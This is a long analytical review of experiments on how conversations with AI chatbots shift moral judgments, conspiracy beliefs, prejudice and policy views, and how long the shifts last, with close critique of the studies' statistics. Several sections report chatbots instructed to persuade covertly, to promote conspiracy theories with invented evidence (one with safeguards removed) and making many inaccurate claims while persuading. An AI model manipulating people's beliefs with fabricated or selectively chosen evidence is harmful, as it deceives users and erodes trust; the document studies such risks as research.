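Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how much moral judgments change without a chatbot. They had 288 people, nearly all British, rate six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and changed the characters' names to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. Over 20 dilemmas, that would be about three reversals per person, roughly as many as Lyu's chatbots seem to have caused. But spontaneous reversals go in both directions and largely cancel out in a group's average, while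 the chatbots' effects added up. Spontaneous changes also tended not to last, as people who had changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change again by a third.

This instability makes it less likely that Lyu's participants were just repeating 20 remembered answers. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, it also makes it harder to infer a lasting outlook from a single set of judgments. Some people do keep thinking about the dilemmas between sessions. Of those who returned for the third session, 46.5% said they had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma outside the study.

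Memory could more easily explain the effect of the rule-based chatbot than that of the outcome-based one. A rule against harm favours refusing in all 20 dilemmas, so participants could have reproduced the shift just by remembering that refusing was the right answer. A concern for outcomes favours accepting the harm in ten dilemmas and refusing it in the other ten. To reproduce that pattern, participants had to consider the consequences in each case or remember each case separately. The outcome-based shift also lasted better, which is the best evidence in the study for a real change of outlook.

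Using new dilemmas at the follow-up would have helped to show whether people's outlook had changed or they were remembering their earlier answers and the arguments they had heard. The researchers could also have had people discuss only half of the dilemmas, then compared their answers to the two halves two weeks later. A changed outlook should affect both halves, while memory would mostly affect the discussed half.

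### From dilemmas to public policy

Lyu's second study did include questions that the chatbots had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including compulsory organ donation, legal euthanasia and a ban on most private gun ownership. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it, both from 1 to 7.

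The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each chatbot's effect on policy views came through changes in rule and outcome scores. The rule-based chatbot lowered agreement with ten of the 11 policies, and willingness to vote for all 11, by raising rule scores. The significant effects on agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 points, and the largest was for abortion rights. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant effect on any policy through outcome scores.

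Lyu and colleagues had predicted this difference. People who care about outcomes can disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be, so they may not all move the same way. People who care about rules may want to avoid responsibility for breaking one, so they may prefer to leave existing policy alone.

Still, this pattern is strange if participants had absorbed a rule-based morality. A rule against harm is a clear reason to oppose torturing terrorists, but not to oppose restrictions on guns. A simpler explanation is that participants had just finished a session in which the chatbot's principles favoured refusal 20 times in a row, and they kept refusing. Process dissociation gives a high rule score to anyone who tends to say no, so a high score could reflect either this habit or respect for rules.

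The mediation analysis also has a problem, because it multiplies two numbers and random assignment supports only the first. The first is the rule-based chatbot's effect on the rule score, which it raised by 0.63 compared with the control group. For abortion rights, an indirect effect of -0.52 then implies that people whose rule score was one unit higher agreed with the policy about 0.8 points less. This second number may reflect other differences between people. Religious participants, for example, may be more likely both to reject harm in dilemmas and to oppose abortion. Making people reject more harm would not make them religious, so a chatbot could do this without changing their views on abortion, and the analysis would still produce a negative indirect effect.

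An indirect effect doesn't establish that the chatbot group ended up less supportive than the control group, because other effects of the conversation could offset it. Participants also rated the policies in the same session as the dilemmas, so the results can't show whether any transfer lasted even a day.

### Five minutes on everyday wrongs

The Hong Kong study used milder cases, such as a judge who takes on a friend's trial or a father who insists that his son become a pilot. Each participant rated eight scenes. After four, they talked for five minutes with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and after the other four they talked about a harmless topic. The persuasive chatbot ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its instructions were to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and never to reveal which way it was pushing.

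If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up harms and neglected duties. Teng and colleagues started with 53 participants, and 47 of them rated the scenes again 14 to 16 days later:

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
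| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Not discussed (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The lenient ratings differ slightly from those given earlier because the earlier ones covered only the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions.

The evidence that the effect grew is weak. Neither of the further changes after the conversation was statistically significant, and ratings of undiscussed scenes also fell by 0.2 points over the whole period. After subtracting the change in the undiscussed scenes, the shift towards leniency is 0.47 points both right after the conversation and two weeks later.

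Teng and colleagues base the claim on Cohen's d, but the values they report don't match their t-tests. For the overall effect of the persuasive chatbot, they report t(50) = 3.514 with a d of 0.181, and at follow-up t(44) = 2.081 with a d of 0.413. When the same people take part in both conditions, d is t divided by the square root of the number of people. By that formula, the effect shrank from 3.514 / √51 = 0.49 right after the conversation to 2.081 / √45 = 0.31 at follow-up.

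The 0.413 printed as d equals the standard deviation of the differences at follow-up, which should be the divisor used to calculate d. Printing the standard deviation in place of d would also explain the 0.735 for leniency better than an unusually small divisor would. If all the printed values are standard deviations, the real d for strictness went from 0.79 to 0.65, and for leniency, among the same 26 people, from 0.54 to 0.51. Both effects would still be sizeable, but neither would have grown.

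### When the chatbot always pushes towards the middle

The chatbot pushed ratings in the same direction that regression to the mean would move them anyway. The researchers' overall persuasion index makes this problem worse, because it counts any move in the chatbot's direction as positive for discussed scenes, but counts rises as positive and falls as negative for undiscussed scenes. Suppose someone rates one scene of each kind 8 and, two weeks later, without any influence, rates both 7. The discussed scene adds 0.125 to the index for persuasion, and the undiscussed one subtracts 0.125 from the index for the control condition.

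Over two weeks this drift could be large. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between ratings a week apart. If the Hong Kong ratings were equally stable, they would keep about 66% of their distance from the average. With no persuasion at all, scenes that started at 7.48, which is 1.90 above the average for undiscussed scenes, would fall to 6.83. They actually fell to 6.81. Scenes that started at 3.19 would rise to about 4.0, but they actually rose to 4.67. On these assumptions, regression could account for all of the leniency at follow-up and about half of the strictness. It would account for less if everyday scenes produce steadier ratings than trolley-style dilemmas, which they may.

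Teng and colleagues' comparison with undiscussed scenes, described above, makes regression an unlikely cause of the immediate effect, which was clearer for strictness (p = 0.008) than for leniency (p = 0.045). For the following two weeks, however, they compared only the changes after the conversation. Measuring how much persuasion remained would require comparing the total change since the first rating in discussed and undiscussed scenes that started equally high. The change in the undiscussed scenes' ratings may have partly or completely caught up with the change in the discussed ones.

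### Signs of a deeper change

If the chatbot had changed how people think about wrongdoing, it should also have changed their views on punishment, but that effect was weak. When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings did not change significantly. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 right after the conversation and to 4.25 two weeks later, and only the later rise was significant. Regression to the mean would also produce a delayed rise from a low starting point. Teng and colleagues respond that their instructions targeted only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate judgment. That may be right, but it suggests that the chatbot changed particular answers more than the outlook behind them.

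The effect may, however, have spread to undiscussed scenes among the 21 of the 47 participants whom the chatbot pushed only towards leniency. The published averages imply that their ratings of these scenes also fell, from about 5.8 before the conversations to 5.4 two weeks later. But these participants had given no low ratings to the scenes they discussed, so some of them may just have been in a severe mood on the first day.

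The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. They infer this because participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that a pleasant chatbot is trying to change their mind, and the researchers did not ask participants directly whether they had noticed. If they had, some may have adjusted their answers to oblige. The researchers took one useful precaution against this by using an experimenter who spoke no Chinese, so that participants could talk to the chatbot without worrying about being judged.

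### Larger samples and longer waits

As of December 2026, neither study appears to have a published replication. Benjamin Becker, who supervised the Hong Kong research, nevertheless describes it in an interview in Ming Pao's *AI Era* as evidence that five minutes with AI can change a person's moral standards. Larger experiments on attitudes with a strong moral element have found smaller effects, and in some of them much of the effect soon faded.

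In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with an AI about immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice immediately afterwards (d = 0.12), but this effect was much smaller than those in Hong Kong or in Lyu's studies. Prejudice towards a group is probably harder to change than a rating of an invented scene, because people have had years to form it.

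Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tested conversations about transgender rights. GPT-4o tailored its arguments to each person's moral values over about six exchanges, while a control group had no conversation. The researchers analysed 2,681 people immediately and 1,155 a week later. These are their most fully adjusted estimates, which take account of earlier views and of who dropped out:

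| | Right after | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with equal rights and protections | 0.09 | 0.09 |

None of the three effects was statistically significant after a week. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains diminished, which fits the results for warmth and willingness to act. But the estimate for equal rights, the closest of the three to a moral attitude, hardly changed. It lost significance because more than half of the participants had dropped out, and the remaining data can't show whether the effect lasted in full or vanished.

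*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis, followed people for much longer. 632 Americans rated the idea of a legal market in kidneys, then either wrote a paragraph about it (the control group) or exchanged a few messages with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued in favour. The chatbot group's attitudes changed more than the control group's, with a difference of d = 0.42 right afterwards and 0.26 after a week. After seven and 18 weeks the differences were 0.14 and 0.13, and neither was significant.

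After 18 weeks, the chatbot group was still more favourable than at the start, up from 3.95 to 4.27 on a nine-point scale, and Sheen calls the change durable for that reason. Comparison with the control group is a better test, and it doesn't settle whether any effect remained. Only 350 people were left in the study by then, so it could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

In the kidney study, outcome-based arguments moved people by 0.65 points and rule-based arguments by 0.45, but the difference was not significant. Either kind of argument can evidently lead people to favour the same practice, so a moral attitude can change without a change in the general principles that Lyu and colleagues tried to measure.

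In a second study, Sheen found that a week after the conversation, participants who remembered it more vividly had become more favourable, but those who remembered its arguments accurately had not shifted more than others. This is some evidence against the idea that changed attitudes last because people remember the chatbot's reasons. But the change in attitude may have made the memory more vivid, since a conversation that changes someone's mind is probably easier to remember.

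## How long do changes in factual belief last after a dialogue with an AI?

In the kidney-market study, the chatbot's effect was no longer detectable after seven weeks. The strongest evidence of a lasting effect comes from research on conspiracy theories, which are mostly disputes about facts. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could argue Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. *Science*, which published the paper, warned readers in June 2026 about errors in its data, and the researchers have since released corrected data. If a moral view depends on a factual belief, a lasting change in the belief might change the moral view too.

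### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI condensed this into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who rated it above the midpoint. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 60% of these people to talk with a chatbot that had been given their reasons and tried to refute them. The other 40% talked with the chatbot about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

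The chatbot's arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat did. Belief fell by 21% from its starting level in the chatbot group and by 1% in the control group. These figures imply that the chatbot group's average fell from roughly 82 to 65, so the typical participant still leaned towards the theory. In the chatbot group, 27% of people ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% in the control group.

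These participants had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, which might have made some of them more willing to endorse one. The second experiment left out this list, and the effect was 12.3 points. It was 11 points in an additional experiment with less attentive survey-takers. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world.

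Only the first experiment included follow-ups, 10 days and two months later. After two months, average belief differed by 0.03 points from its level right after the conversation, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. However, 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Costello and colleagues estimate that if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the immediate effect.

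This second estimate is more informative than the stable average. Everyone started above 50, so regression to the mean would tend to lower belief in the control group over two months, and the gap between the groups could narrow even if the chatbot group's answers stayed the same. The 12.7-point estimate counts dropouts as unchanged. If people dropped out of both groups equally often, the effect among those who stayed would be about 14.8 points (12.7 / 0.86). That would be 88% of the initial effect, about twice the share Hackenburg and colleagues found for political views after one month.

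### What the correction changed

The warning in *Science* was an expression of concern, which a journal issues while it evaluates a problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and that a mistake in merging data added extra rows to the public data set. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

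On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added the corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After the corrected screening, the first experiment has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original abstract gave a total of 2,190 believers. The revised abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later.

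The more precise estimates above, including the 14% dropout, come from the original analysis, so they may change slightly. The margins of error may change too. The paper described robust standard errors, which allow for answers that vary more in some groups than in others, but the corrected analysis uses ordinary ones. This doesn't affect the estimates.

The sample shrank by only about 4% overall, although larger changes in who was included could have partly offset each other. Independent replication is more reassuring. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. But reproducing the immediate fall in belief would not confirm the two-month result. In the original research, that result comes from the 748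 people in the first experiment, minus those who dropped out.

### Why evidence matters

If the chatbot's evidence changes people's minds, removing the evidence should remove the effect. *Just the Facts* tested this with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The chatbot still reduced belief when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when its explanations were short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only in the version where GPT-4 tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

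With about 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect of persuasion without evidence, but only one much smaller than the usual effect. The researchers also found that reasoning-based tactics were the only ones that significantly accounted for the change in belief. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the chatbot chose its tactics partly in response to what each person said.

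Appealing to people's values added little in *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Two chatbots checked the facts, but one tailored its information to each person's claims and the other tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

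People's belief that they are talking to an AI does not seem to explain the effect either. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

This differs from the experiments on moral dilemmas, where a bare recommendation could change people's answers. The lasting fall in conspiracy belief fits Landes and colleagues' prediction that opinions last longer when they rest on arguments, but conspiracy theories differ from dilemmas in many other ways. A fair test would give some people reasons and others a bare recommendation on the same question, then follow both groups for the same number of weeks.

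### Chatbots can also raise belief

Participants usually can't check a chatbot's claims while they are talking to it, so false evidence might persuade them as well as true evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against it, in most cases with permission to invent evidence. These are the average changes in belief, in points:

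| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | -12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | -12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | -11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 |

The study had no control group, because control participants in earlier work had hardly changed their beliefs after chatting about something else. Regression to the mean is also a smaller problem than it is among committed believers, since participants started close to the middle of the scale. Participants may still have guessed which way the researchers expected their beliefs to move.

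The averages don't show that large changes were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while only 7% of those who heard arguments for it moved that far toward it. The chatbot's supporting arguments gave many people the impression that a theory might have some merit, while its refutations led a smaller number to largely abandon one.

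The instruction to be accurate weakened the case for a conspiracy theory in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory at all, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the 11.9-point increase with standard GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues attribute the smaller overall increase largely to the conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. But the drop from 11.9 to 7.6 points is more than half of the overall drop from 11.9 to 4.6, so the restriction on inventing evidence seems to have mattered at least as much.

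A chatbot can mislead people with true facts by choosing them selectively and leaving out their context. In the quarter of conversations where standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points. GPT-5.2 was harder to misuse. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

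The researchers told everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory that it might have lied to them, then had them talk to another chatbot that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came immediately and included a warning that few people would receive in ordinary life.

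Because everyone received a correction in the same session, the experiments can't show how long an uncorrected false belief would last. It might last as long as the effect of a refutation, since both depend on apparent evidence. But it might fade sooner, because people would be more likely to come across contrary information.

Changes in private belief carried over to what people said they would post more when the AI argued against the theory than when it argued for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the proportion willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was significant. People may be more careful about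 what they share than about what they privately believe.

### From conspiracy theories to prejudice

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues examined whether a factual correction can also change how people feel about a group. They recruited 1,224 US adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was more likely true than false, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to refute it, and a control group discussed working from home. A third group also discussed working from home, then read that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

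The refutation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group, and by 9.3 points compared with the group that read the message. The message alone seems to have lowered belief by about 4 points, which may have been because some people deferred to the AI's verdict and others gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Most of the 13.1-point drop probably came from the evidence and the conversation itself.

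Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how favourably they saw Jews. Across the whole sample, the refutation made no significant difference (0.95 points). But among the 266 people whose initial rating was below 50, it raised ratings by 7.3 points compared with the control group.

That group made up 22% of the sample, so its gain alone would have raised the overall average by about 1.6 points. The other participants' ratings therefore can't have risen on average. They had rated Jews at 50 or above despite believing an antisemitic conspiracy theory, so for many of them the belief evidently did not produce open dislike. Those who gave very high ratings also had little room to raise them.

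Rabb and colleagues take the result as evidence that conspiracy beliefs help to cause prejudice. That is plausible, but they randomly assigned the conversation, not the change in belief. Claude may have described Jewish people sympathetically or mentioned their history of persecution, which could have raised the ratings even if nobody had stopped believing the theory. An equally sympathetic conversation that did not address the theory would have helped to test this. A favourability rating is also only indirect evidence about moral attitudes, because a person can dislike a group and still think it wrong to treat its members worse.

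The researchers contacted everyone again five to six weeks later, and 896 people answered. In the group that had heard the refutation, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 right after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the initial drop remained. But belief had also fallen in the control group by then, and the researchers estimate that only 49% of the refutation's effect remained. By that estimate, the effect shrank from 13.1 points to about 6.4, and nearly half of the 12-point fall between the first and last ratings would have happened without the refutation.

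Rabb and colleagues' 49% measures how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at follow-up. It is therefore not a retained share in the usual sense, and it can also pick up changes that the conversation did not cause. A simple comparison of the groups at follow-up showed a lasting effect on belief, so the main uncertainty is its size. Part of the difference from the 88% in the earlier research may come from the method of calculation.

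Among people who had started below 50, the same method suggests that 53% of the gain in favourability remained, or about 4 points. The simple comparison found no significant difference, but the study could easily have missed a lasting gain of 4 points. If these people returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 195 of them took part in the follow-up. Based on the margin of error in the first session, the margin for a group that size would be about 4.5 points either way.

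### Which moral views depend on facts?

A factual correction gives someone a reason to change a moral view only if the view depends on the corrected belief. One person may support the death penalty because they think it deters murder, and another because they think murderers deserve to die. Convincing evidence that executions do not deter murder would give only the first person a reason to reconsider. Their answers to a survey question about whether the death penalty is morally acceptable would not, alone, reveal this difference.

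This limits how much a correction can move the average, however long it lasts. Suppose that 40 of 100 supporters base their support entirely on deterrence, and a chatbot convinces a quarter of those 40 that deterrence doesn't work. At most 10 of the 100 would have a reason to withdraw their support. A chatbot could have a large and permanent effect on a factual belief but a small effect on the associated moral view.

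Other moral debates also involve both factual and moral disagreements. Research on fish could change the mind of someone who eats them because she believes they can't feel pain, but not of someone who thinks animal pain doesn't matter. People who agree on every biological detail can still disagree about whether a fetus is a person, even though that looks like a factual question, so a chatbot with better facts may not settle it.

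The trolley and laptop dilemmas give the facts in the question, so a chatbot has no factual beliefs to correct. It can only recommend an answer or draw attention to one side. The two-month follow-up on conspiracy beliefs is therefore poor evidence that a change in judgment about these dilemmas would last, even though a chatbot can easily produce one.

People's explanations of their views may not show whether those views depend on a factual belief. Someone who already dislikes Jews may accept a conspiracy theory because it seems to justify the dislike, and may look for another justification after a chatbot refutes it. Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that prejudice may drive belief in this way. But attitudes improved among the people who disliked Jews most after the chatbot refuted the theory, which suggests that prejudice is not the whole explanation, unless something else in the conversation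 improved their attitudes.

Researchers could ask participants beforehand whether they would keep their moral view if a particular factual belief turned out to be false. They could then correct that belief for a randomly chosen half, and measure both the belief and the moral view months later. If the moral view depends on the belief, the correction should mainly change the moral views of people who had said they would reconsider. The changes in belief and moral view may not last equally long. A person might forget the evidence but keep the new attitude, or remember the evidence but return to the old attitude around friends who hold it.

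Falsehoods can also change a moral view that depends on a fact. Rabb and colleagues cite a British experiment in which people became more prejudiced after encountering the false claim that Jews had stayed away from work on 9/11. In the 2026 experiments, chatbots could shift belief in a 9/11 "inside job" more than any other belief.

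## How far do AI conversations move views on policy, and how much remains months later?

Views on public policy usually rest on a mix of facts, values and party loyalties, so correcting one false belief rarely settles them. A single conversation with a chatbot can still move them by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12 to 17 points in Costello and colleagues' two main experiments on conspiracy theories. The change also seems to fade faster. About two-fifths of it remained after a month in the largest experiments, and a seventh remained after about ten months in a later study.

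### Seven hundred political positions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, which consisted of three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 42,357 different participants, or 76,977 if people who joined more than one experiment are counted each time. Participants talked with 19 LLMs about 707 political positions, on subjects such as housing, taxation, immigration and national security.

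On average, a persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with the control group. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 and Grok-3 moved them 9.1. An older version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the newer one, moved them 8.6. The two versions differed in their post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. That difference mattered more than size, since the researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant added about 0.4 points.

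A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model.

The researchers also randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies. Chatbots that focused on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that seem better suited to moral disagreement, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than this basic instruction. Moral reframing ties a position to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's own views.

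Many of the factual claims were wrong. An LLM with access to web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. But only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it concentrated on facts, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

A month after the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people who had talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the effect remained for conversations about ten issues from opinion polls, and 42% for conversations about a much wider range of issues. If the people who returned had initially moved by about 9 points, like the full sample, 36% amounts to a little over 3 points. The researchers did this follow-up only for GPT-4o, so the shares may not hold for more persuasive models.

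### AI against debaters and canvassers

Some of the same researchers later compared AI with people who persuade others as a sport or for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments, the first three of which covered ten British policy questions. They instructed all six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to focus on information. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

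These are the average effects of the human persuaders, in points on a 100-point scale, and the AI's lead over each group:

| Persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They improved by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

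The setting may have favoured the AI. Everyone had to type, and the humans could not paste in prepared text and were writing to strangers. Door-to-door canvassers have changed attitudes for months in field experiments, so the 6.9 points may understate what canvassers can do in person.

### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. To test whether this mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' speed and length. With those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12.

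Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The researchers used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of accurate claims accounted for less (75%), which suggests that inaccurate claims helped too. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

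The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, though. Limiting the AI changed the length and speed of its replies as well as the number of claims, so any of the three could have mattered. The debaters' results also don't fit this explanation well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their average conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a new average of between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have made up for having fewer claims in some other way.

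The 2025 experiments provide better evidence in one respect, because the researchers assigned the strategies at random. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. But an instruction to focus on facts may also change a chatbot's tone and the structure of its arguments.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of two leading candidates before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They told some of the chatbots not to use facts. In both countries, people who had heard opposite sides ended up about 10 points apart on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. When the chatbots avoided facts, the gap was about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

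It is less clear whether false claims persuade people better than true ones. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. People seem to respond to what looks like information, and often can't tell whether it is true.

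This makes the results harder to apply to moral questions where a chatbot has few facts to cite. It can cite dozens of statistics about a carbon tax, but almost none about whether someone must still keep a promise to a friend who has died.

### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the 2026 study to answer again. From the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people did so, or about 69% of the 4,055 who had taken part. They had waited between five and ten months, with a median of ten:

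| | Right after | At follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | -1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's effect was still detectable, unlike the human persuaders'. The researchers report that 14% of the AI's effect remained, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 26%.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, meaning that they had not published a plan for it before collecting the data. They did reuse the statistical models preregistered for the main results, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable analysis. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. That makes the comparison between these two groups more trustworthy, but not the 1.9-point estimate, which comes from a comparison with the control group.

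At follow-up, people who had talked to an AI were still 1.5 points closer to the persuader's side than people who had talked to a human. But the AI's influence didn't necessarily fade more slowly. If the human persuaders had also retained 14% of their effect, as the AI did, about 1 point would have remained, which is well within their confidence interval.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that demand effects, where participants say what they think researchers want to hear, can't easily explain a change that lasts for months. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points reflect persuasion, but it doesn't rule out demand effects in the 11 points that disappeared. If demand effects had contributed 3 of the original 12.9 points, persuasion would have started at 9.9 points, and about a fifth of it would have lasted.

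The follow-up also doesn't always measure the lasting effect of a single conversation. The 4,055 participants had about 16,000 conversations in total. Within an experiment, each person discussed a different issue every time, but someone who joined two experiments could discuss the same issue twice.

An average of 1.9 points could also mean that everyone kept a seventh of the change, or that one person in seven kept all of it while the rest returned to their old views. Only in the second case would anyone have really changed their mind for most of a year.

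Most of the effect faded even though the AI had given people plenty of reasons. This seems to count against Landes and colleagues' prediction that opinions last longer when they rest on arguments. But people who read dozens of claims in fifteen minutes may not think each one through. They may instead take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, much as they might rely on a bare recommendation. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one of several explanations they can't separate with their data. They add that if people had thought less carefully, the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of slower human persuaders, but they saw no sign of that.

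In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser or to the control chatbot. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 to divide, and neither effect was detectable.

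The effect on donations may not have faded faster than the effect on attitudes. If 14% of Claude's effect on donations had remained, it would have been 3 pence. The researchers could easily have missed an effect that small, since the margin of error on the original estimate was already 4.7 pence.

### American voters a month later

Lin and colleagues also studied Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), and a chatbot then argued for one of the two. The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart, so each chatbot moved people by about 1.5 points on average. The much larger gaps in Canada and Poland suggest Americans had firmer views about these two candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

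More than a month later, 84% of the Americans answered again. Lin and colleagues estimate that 34% of the effect remained, with a confidence interval from 23% to 44%. If everyone who didn't answer again had gone back to their original view, the figure would be 25%. A direct comparison of the two groups gives 26%, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

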